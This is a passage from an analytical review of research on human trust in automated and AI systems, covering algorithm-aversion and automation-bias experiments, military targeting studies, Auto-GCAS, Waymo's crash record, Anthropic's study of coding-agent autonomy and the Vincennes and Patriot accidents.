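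In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Allowing small adjustments worked about as well as allowing larger ones. If people had mainly wanted to correct errors, they should have preferred the larger allowance, so they seem to have wanted some control over the result. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2025) lists a desire for agency among the causes of aversion, along with moral or emotional reactions against judgment by algorithms. Letting users make small adjustments may therefore persuade some who would refuse a fully autonomous version. If the algorithm is better than they are, their adjustments will often make its output worse, but a tight limit keeps the loss small.

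Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in 2019. In six experiments, summarised in *The Confidence Transfer*, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants lost faith in an algorithm after seeing it fail, whereas people who see only advice labelled "algorithm" have not seen any failures. People may start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly because they expected no mistakes. The alternative to the algorithm also matters, since someone who trusts it more than a stranger may still trust herself more than either.

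Later research has found both tendencies, depending on the circumstances. According to the studies reviewed in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field, and acceptance is greater among people with more education. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* reports that aversion increases when a task is subjective or emotional, and when a high-risk decision raises ethical concerns. Choosing targets in war has several of these features, which suggests that soldiers should lean towards aversion, but experiments with military tasks only partly support this.

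### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. The countries were Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents judged by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft, learning after each whether they were right, and then identified ten more with some features hidden and seven or ten seconds for each.

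After most of these ten answers, respondents received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They read that this adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Respondents could then keep or change their answer. In a control condition, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

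Horowitz and Kahn also built an index of each respondent's background in AI from their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance that a respondent would change an answer after advice from the AI was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle of the index and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

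The fall at the top of the index is less certain than the rise because few respondents scored that high. About three-quarters scored below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer could also be the right choice, since the advice was sometimes correct. Respondents who had done badly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes they made on the AI's advice were improvements, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background.

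Confidence in their own ability made people rely less on advice. Those who got all five practice aircraft wrong later changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, while those who got all five right changed 18%. But good and bad performers followed the well-tested human analyst equally often, about 24% of the time, and respondents followed this analyst more than any other adviser. When the adviser's testing was incomplete, though, they followed the AI more often than the human. They may have assumed that even an unfinished algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a half-trained person.

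Respondents whose general trust in AI was above the median were substantially more likely to follow the AI if it was described as extensively tested. The description made little difference to those below the median, which suggests that test results may not win over sceptics. But respondents read only a sentence about the testing, and a fuller account might have more effect.

### Cadets at West Point

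In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory international relations course and earned a tiny bonus mark for taking part. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under.

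Cadets changed 14% of their answers after receiving advice, and the public changed 23%. These figures come from the study's tables of descriptive statistics and include changes both toward and against the advice. The discussion of the results gives overall switching rates about half as large, .065 for cadets and .116 for the public. Kahn and colleagues do not define these lower rates, so it is safer to use them to compare groups than as absolute rates. On either measure, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public.

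Kahn and colleagues break down only the lower set of figures by type of adviser. Cadets switched at a rate of .085 when the adviser was well tested and .046 when it was not. The public's rates were nearly the same, at .117 and .114 respectively. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

The cadets relied more on the adviser described as well tested, as anyone who publishes test results would hope. But the correctness of the advice was random, so that adviser was no more reliable than the other, and the cadets had no way of knowing this. A description of testing can evidently change what future officers do, and a false description could mislead them.

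To separate good reliance from bad, Kahn and colleagues examined the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where respondents could check each aircraft against a guide. They sorted the responses into four outcomes.

| Outcome | AI's advice | Respondent | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use | Right | Switched to it | roughly 5% | roughly 6% |
| Algorithm aversion | Right | Did not switch | 45.1% | 44.4% |
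| Automation bias | Wrong | Switched to it | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Correct rejection | Wrong | Did not switch | roughly 41% | roughly 46% |

Kahn and colleagues reported the percentages for algorithm aversion and automation bias. The other two rows are estimates that assume half of the advice was right, and they could be off by several percentage points.

Judging by the number of trials, each percentage is a share of all the AI's advice in these rounds, both right and wrong. This makes automation bias look rarer than it was, because it can occur only when the advice is wrong. For those trials, the study's statistical model predicts that members of the public would follow the advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, less than half as often.

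The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. If about half of the advice was correct, about 90% of the people who received correct advice count as averse to it, but most of them cannot have been rejecting the machine. A respondent who correctly called an aircraft friendly and kept her answer when the AI agreed appears to count as averse, even though she had no different answer to switch to. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

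They nevertheless conclude that cadets were as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice, and that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The coding makes both conclusions doubtful. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so more of them probably had no need to switch. Cadets could therefore have been more willing to accept a correction when they needed one, even though the two groups had equal rates of "aversion". Counting only the people whose first answer was wrong would settle the question. It matters because rejecting a correct machine can kill people too, as it did when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988.

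### Why the cadets did better

West Point cadets learn about AI, and this training is a plausible reason for their results. But Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to it, and they say they cannot prove it was the cause. Defense One (2026) nonetheless reported as good news that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets the researchers invited completed the survey, so these volunteers might have resisted bad advice just as well when they first arrived.

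The two groups also took part three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. By 2025, many people had seen chatbots give fluent, confident and wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of AI and has not changed. This is a good answer about ability, but it doesn't rule out a change in how readily young people take an AI's word. A new public sample from 2025 would help separate the effect of the date from that of the academy.

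The study's statistical model gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of AI explains the difference. Cadets followed wrong advice less often after the model controlled for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex, and none of these factors had a significant effect. The cause could be some part of military training that the index does not capture, or a difference in effort. The public's practice score of 52% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject a confident adviser.

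Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public in some respects and more cautious in others. Kahn and colleagues measured net agreement, which is the percentage who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree. Net agreement that AI has many beneficial applications was 87.7 among cadets and 72.5 among the public. Net agreement that AI is dangerous was also higher among cadets, at 36.2 against 16.2, but net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans was lower, at −6.9 against 26.6.

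### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a task in which they could not check the advice for themselves, unlike respondents in the West Point study's easier rounds. The researchers had participants play the operator of an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its advice, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

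The robot introduced itself as fallible and then gave random opinions, disagreeing with participants half of the time whether or not they were right.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

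When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their minds. The robot's body had little influence. In the laboratory, a life-size humanoid had no more effect than a projection of one. Online, people reversed 65.1% of their answers in response to a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid.

Participants' uncertainty mattered more. Laboratory participants who stood by their answer against the robot had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, and those who gave in had started at 49. People who thought the robot was intelligent also gave in more often. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85.

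Deferring made sense for participants who believed, falsely, that the robot was more capable than they were. Suppose that a person is right with probability *a* and a robot with probability *r*, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, with probability proportional to *r*(1 − *a*) for the robot and *a*(1 − *r*) for the person. The robot is therefore more likely to be right whenever *r* is greater than *a*.

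Participants had little chance to discover that the belief was false, because nobody told them during the task whether their answers were right. Their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. If participants were right 72% of the time and the robot 90%, they would disagree on about 32% of trials, or four in twelve. They actually disagreed on six. A difference of two is easy to miss or attribute to chance, and a participant who noticed it might have concluded that she was the one guessing.

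Holbrook and colleagues' experiment is informative about moments when operators can't look again, ask a colleague or wait. In practice, operators often have these options, and the researchers did not intend the task to reproduce how armed forces identify targets.

### Soldiers who resist the machine

Two experiments with military participants produced no sign that people deferred to the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian trainee officers to guard a patrol with a remotely operated gun. In filmed scenes of about twenty seconds, a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. Participants had to decide whether to shoot, under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some scenes had labels like those of real object-recognition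 software, and some of the labels were wrong.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong, although a correct label could have prevented many mistaken shots. In one set of scenes, participants chose correctly far less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that at the higher video resolution about 93% of decisions were correct with the rifle and only about 29% with the camera.

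Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted what they could see over the labels, and note that the instructions had warned them the labels might be wrong. Holbrook's robot had also told participants that it could be wrong, so a warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dobos's participants could still see the stranger when they decided, whereas Holbrook's had only a fading memory of a symbol. However, Dobos's study had 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

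Israeli military personnel showed a clearer preference for humans. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 personnel took part in two experiments with a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information.

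Shereshevsky and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, although legal scholars often assume that soldiers will approve whatever such a system recommends. The result is good evidence that a recommendation does not gain authority just by coming from a machine, but weaker evidence that soldiers scrutinise recommendations enough. Comparing approval rates shows which source people prefer, but people who prefer human advice could still approve too many strikes from both sources. People may also take more care when they know researchers are recording their decisions than they would on the hundredth target of a night shift.

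Both groups were deciding whether to kill, so the seriousness of the decision alone cannot explain why the Israelis resisted a machine and Holbrook's participants gave in to one. The difference may depend on whether people think the machine is better at the task. The Israelis were judging whether a strike was justified, and a soldier may feel as competent as any computer to judge that. Holbrook's participants were trying to recall a symbol, and they thought the robot was better at it. The studies differ in many other ways, including the participants' training, so this explanation needs a direct test.

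### Distrusting a machine and following it anyway

People can distrust AI and still think it is accurate. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, 43% of respondents called AI dangerous and 46% thought it more accurate than humans on balance. Someone who holds both views could consistently oppose an autonomous weapon in a poll and, a few minutes later, follow an algorithm's advice to change her answer in an experiment.

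General attitudes also had only a modest effect on what people did. Even respondents with the least background in AI, who were the most averse to it, changed a fifth of their answers after its advice, only five percentage points less than those who relied on it most. In the West Point study, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. Pollsters usually ask about a machine by itself, while a person making a decision compares it with her own judgment. She may follow a machine she thinks is mediocre if she trusts herself less.

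Accepting advice also feels different from handing over control. The person still presses the button, which satisfies much of the desire for agency that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants showed when they asked only for a small adjustment. People become more averse to a machine when they see it make mistakes, but an operator who never learns what a missile hit will not see those mistakes. A person can therefore refuse to let a machine act alone and yet approve nearly everything it proposes.

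Most Americans want a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, but Holbrook's laboratory results show that this might provide little protection. Participants who had identified the target correctly gave way to a wrong robot about 53% of the time, a rate calculated from the accuracy figures before and after the robot disagreed. Participants overall would have caught 72% of the robot's errors if they had kept their first answers, but they caught only about 34% after it disagreed.

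## What happened to trust where autonomous systems went into use

The people in reliance experiments used a robot or algorithm for a few minutes, and nobody's life depended on it. People who work with an autonomous system for months have much more experience on which to judge it. Few researchers have tracked their trust over time, so most of the evidence from systems in service is about whether people leave the system switched on, buy more of it or let it do more.

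### A system that takes control from the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, is unusual in that researchers have studied its users' trust. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground, which fighter pilots sometimes do because they have lost their sense of which way is up or passed out in a hard turn. When Auto-GCAS detects an imminent collision, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands control back. Nobody approves the manoeuvre, and the pilot may be unconscious, but pilots can switch the system off beforehand.

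Earlier collision avoidance systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why this did not prevent enough crashes. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and false alarms make pilots trust real warnings less. But a false alarm does more harm if the system acts on it, because the system's action can ruin an attack run or a low-level flight.

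The designers therefore gave the system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. This ranking implies that if the last two rules conflict, the system should risk a crash rather than interfere too early. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record.

To learn what pilots would regard as interference, the Air Force had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The new limit was a length of time. Earlier designers had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to danger because it doesn't account for the speed of descent. At 1,000 feet, a pilot descending at 100 feet per second is ten seconds from impact, while one descending at 500 feet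 per second is two seconds away.

The engineers called this time the "nuisance budget". It begins once the system can start a recovery without annoying pilots by acting too early, and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS extensively. The lack of false alarms was the main reason they trusted it. They had also seen how reliable it was in tests, and its pull-up was the manoeuvre they had learned in training. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as a collision approaches, so the pilots could anticipate when the system would act. The sample was small, and several of the researchers worked for organisations that had helped to develop the system.

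Ordinary squadron pilots had less experience to judge by. Hickey's *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analysed a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots from shortly after the system entered service in 2014. Only about 12% had experienced an activation, so most must have formed their opinion from training, the system's design or what they heard from others. Pilots who thought the system useful also used it more, but a single survey can't establish which came first, since pilots who keep a system on may come to think it useful.

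For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. The pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS and said that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation. This matters because pilots advance by flying well, and one who feared embarrassment would have a reason to switch the system off.

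Too much trust is also dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe Auto-GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively. The arrows, which help pilots predict what the system will do, could encourage this misuse by showing them how much closer to the ground they can go.

### Counting the saves

According to Air Force Magazine, Auto-GCAS saved two pilots within four months of entering service, the first of them in a steep strafing attack. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. She was announcing the system's sale to Israel, and Lockheed Martin had helped develop it.

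Counting a save requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered without help. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes a disagreement over three activations in another fighter, the F-22. The maker, Lockheed Martin, considered one a definite save, while the Air Force's safety centre counted all three. The totals also do not show how many pilots crashed with the system on, or how many had turned it off.

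The armed forces have nevertheless increasingly accepted the system. Lockheed Martin (2019) reported that the F-35 was getting it seven years earlier than the original date of around 2026. In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin installing it in two more types of aircraft.

Auto-GCAS avoids most of the usual objections to autonomous machines. It acts for a few seconds, only when a fatal crash seems imminent, and it does not choose anyone to kill. It leaves the pilot's job intact. Its success is therefore good evidence that professionals will accept a machine that takes control from them in an emergency, but weak evidence that they would accept one that replaces them for a whole mission.

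A civil system has since gone further by taking over for the rest of a flight. On 20 December 2025, a small passenger aircraft lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and its Garmin Autoland system engaged automatically. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but according to AIN (2026) they left the system engaged out of "conservative judgement", and it landed the aircraft. RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland makes first real world emergency landing after in flight crisis* says that about 1,700 aircraft have the system and that this was its first complete use in a real emergency. The pilots relied on a system unproven in real emergencies, perhaps because they doubted how well they would fly if their oxygen failed.

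### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has pushed both armies to give machines more to do, regardless of what soldiers think of them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator, who flies them, finds the target and decides to strike. Jamming, hills or distance can break the link, and the drone then usually crashes or drifts off course. A drone that can steer itself may still finish the mission.

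Operators are also scarce. A typical strike needs a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensors and the jamming, an engineer to prepare the explosive, and a commander to decide on the attack. CSIS puts the total at three to six people for one small drone hitting one target. At that rate, a hundred simultaneous strikes would occupy 300 to 600 people. As an invented example, if one person could supervise ten drones and software did the other jobs, ten people would be enough. An army short of soldiers would therefore want the software even if it sometimes missed.

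CSIS describes AI target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine in Ukraine. Both can leave the decision to attack with a person. Ukrainian forces also use Delta, a program that combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians into one picture of the battlefield. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map, and in response to soldiers' requests it gained live video with AI analysis and ways to tell friend from foe. CSIS expects software of this kind to eventually choose targets and assign weapons to them.

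The same CSIS paper contradicts itself about how far autonomy has gone. It says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy aboard the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Later it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement.

Both statements could be true under different definitions. The first seems to require a drone that receives only a goal, then plans its route, navigates without satellite signals, finds and identifies a target, and chooses how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon requires much less. The Ukrainian drones used near Bakhmut would probably meet the Pentagon's definition, but it is unclear whether they would meet the stricter one.

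Other evidence about Russia is also ambiguous, including the petrol-station attack that Sparrow was unsure about. The safest conclusion is that both sides have used weapons that complete an attack by themselves within limits people set, and that neither has shown it can hand over a whole mission to a machine. CSIS makes its stronger claim about Russia while recommending that the United States start experimenting with autonomy now.

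Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable cannot be jammed, so the operator keeps control to the end. An army that turns to self-guiding drones because its radio links fail may return to human pilots if the links improve. Its use of the drones shows that it prefers an uncertain strike to no strike, but it may still distrust them considerably.

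### Waymo's growth

Passengers can usually take another car, so their use of driverless taxis is better evidence that they are willing to ride in them. Waymo had opened its service to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Earlier that year NetChoice, an industry lobby group, reported that Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, about ten times as many as two years before.

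Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses regulators' data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August before rising to 357,000 in September, after freeway trips had resumed. Ridership therefore depends on where the cars go and how many there are, as well as on how people feel about them.

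### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table shows crashes per million miles. The counts in the last column are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo's crashes, and the number expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
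| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3, against 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80, against 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183, against 1,024 |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

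Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark by taking the number of crashes in police records for the counties where its cars operate and dividing it by the miles people drove there. They counted only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense city centres have more crashes than suburbs.

People do not report every crash to the police, while Waymo must report even minor contact. The researchers therefore assumed that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and raised the human injury rate accordingly. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%.

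San Francisco also raises Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes, which falls to about 73% without it. The city's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, although Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers.

The result has been fairly stable as the service has grown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, also working with Waymo, found an 85% reduction in injury crashes up to October 2023. The cars have since driven 38 times as far, in more places.

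### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's figures do not cover freeways, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. The comparison therefore understates Waymo's advantage if its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share.

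Deaths are too rare for a separate comparison. If human drivers had roughly one fatal crash every 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over the distance Waymo has driven, but would have none about 7% of the time by chance. Even a record without any deaths would therefore not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Waymo includes deaths in its most serious category but does not claim a separate reduction in them.

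Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its better argument is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

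The cars also get human help. In California they stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in that quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Waymo says the remote staff give the car information about unusual situations, and that the car still counts as autonomous. Even so, the safety record reflects the cars and the staff together, so a company that copied the software but not the staff could not assume the same results.

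Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones and people in old cars. That is the right comparison for predicting how road safety would change if Waymo replaced average driving, but a sober, careful driver in a new car would want a comparison with similar drivers and cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with recent models but did not separate out careful drivers. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

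Despite these limits, the evidence strongly suggests that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of street. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it releases the data, so others can check its calculations.

The record also meets one of the standards people have set in surveys. Liu, Yang and Xu's respondents would tolerate self-driving vehicles that were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe on injury crashes. Yet in 2025, after Waymo had already published similar reductions, 61% of American drivers told AAA they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Many may not have seen the figures, or may not believe a company's account of its own product. Others may want the hundredfold improvement that half of Liu and colleagues' respondents hoped for.

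### How much freedom people give AI agents

Software companies can observe trust in AI agents more directly, because users set how much an agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, studied the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It analysed millions of interactions to find out how much autonomy people grant and how this changes with experience.

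By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports a share of over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9% compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to the summary. This can be consistent with greater trust, because someone who approves each step can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each step ("in the loop") to giving the agent more freedom and intervening when they see a problem ("on the loop"), which is closer to calibrated trust than to blind faith.

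The longest 0.1% of the agents' working periods also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical period stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people allowed them, which it called a "deployment overhang".

Anthropic supported this with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But the model succeeded at such tasks only half of the time, so a user who needs the work to be right has good reason to check on it well before then. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the five hours are the time a person would need and the 45 minutes are the time the agent worked. Anthropic sells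 the agent and benefits when people use it more freely.

Part of the change may also have little to do with trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, includes Anthropic's caution that users may be adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they get to know the product. A new user may not know that automatic approval exists. Use has continued to grow, and Anthropic found in a later report that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

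### Does exposure build trust?

Companies that make autonomous systems often hope that people will trust the systems once they have tried them. The raw figures in Batur and Pendyala's survey support this, with 72% of riders saying they would be comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, compared with 21% of other respondents. But the riders had chosen to ride, so they may already have been more trusting, and one can calculate how strong that selection effect would have to be to explain the whole gap.

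About 7% of adults had ridden. Comfortable riders made up 5% of all adults, and comfortable non-riders made up 19.5%. If riding changed nobody's mind, then about 20% of comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with 2.6% of the others. The gap in comfort between riders and non-riders could therefore exist without any effect of experience if comfortable people were about eight times as likely to ride.

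That ratio is large but not implausible. In the same survey, people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and age predicts interest in driverless cars much less well than comfort with them does. Selection could therefore account for most or all of the gap, although a pleasant first ride probably reassures some people.

The figures on AI agents have a similar weakness, because people who dislike an agent stop using it. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always approve the agent's actions automatically, while the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of users who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%, even though nobody has changed their habits or come to trust the agent more. Anthropic found an increase of about this size.

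The most experienced users are an unusual group. Anthropic's comparison by experience covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first session would show how many of them changed as they gained experience.

Better evidence would come from people who did not choose their exposure, such as passengers on driverless metros, since commuters generally take whichever line goes to work. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Paris converted its oldest line to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012. Daily passengers on the Paris line encountered the new trains whether or not they trusted them. Surveying the same passengers before and after the change would be a much fairer test than comparing people who have and have not booked a robotaxi. The results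 might still not apply to cars, because a train has a track to itself.

The F-16 pilots also had little choice about flying with Auto-GCAS, because the Air Force installed it in the aircraft they already flew. Self-selection is therefore a less likely explanation for their trust than for that of Waymo's passengers. But it is harder to establish that the pilots' trust grew, because Hickey surveyed them after the system had entered service and did not measure their trust beforehand.

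## Accidents and what they did to trust

When an autonomous system kills someone, the investigators' report can show how people came to trust the machine too much or too little. However, a single case can't show how often the system fails or how it compares with people doing the same job without it. Investigators also know the outcome, so they can easily overestimate how obvious the warning signs were at the time.

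### An airliner and two friendly jets

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and controlled its missiles. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

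Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's reports with what Aegis had recorded. Crew members had described an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations also blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew.

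The crew seem to have misread Aegis rather than decided to overrule it. The case is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion, though people often conclude from it that the crew should have trusted the machine. Aegis gave them data but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Its large screens did not display altitude, so an operator had to compare successive readings on a small one to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. An operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty recommended better displays, and the Navy paid for research on decisions under stress. It kept Aegis and put it on dozens more ships. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

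Fifteen years later, American crews made the opposite mistake with Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked the communications equipment to check with other units. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

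On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution, and that an officer who saw an apparent missile ordered the launchers to "ready" in preparation. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

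John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot accidents for the US Army, concluded that operators had trusted the automation without question. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and that routine drills had not prepared Patriot crews to overrule it. By his count, American crews made eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. But a Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. Both rates are correct, and the accidents alone are not enough to determine which is the better measure of Patriot's safety.

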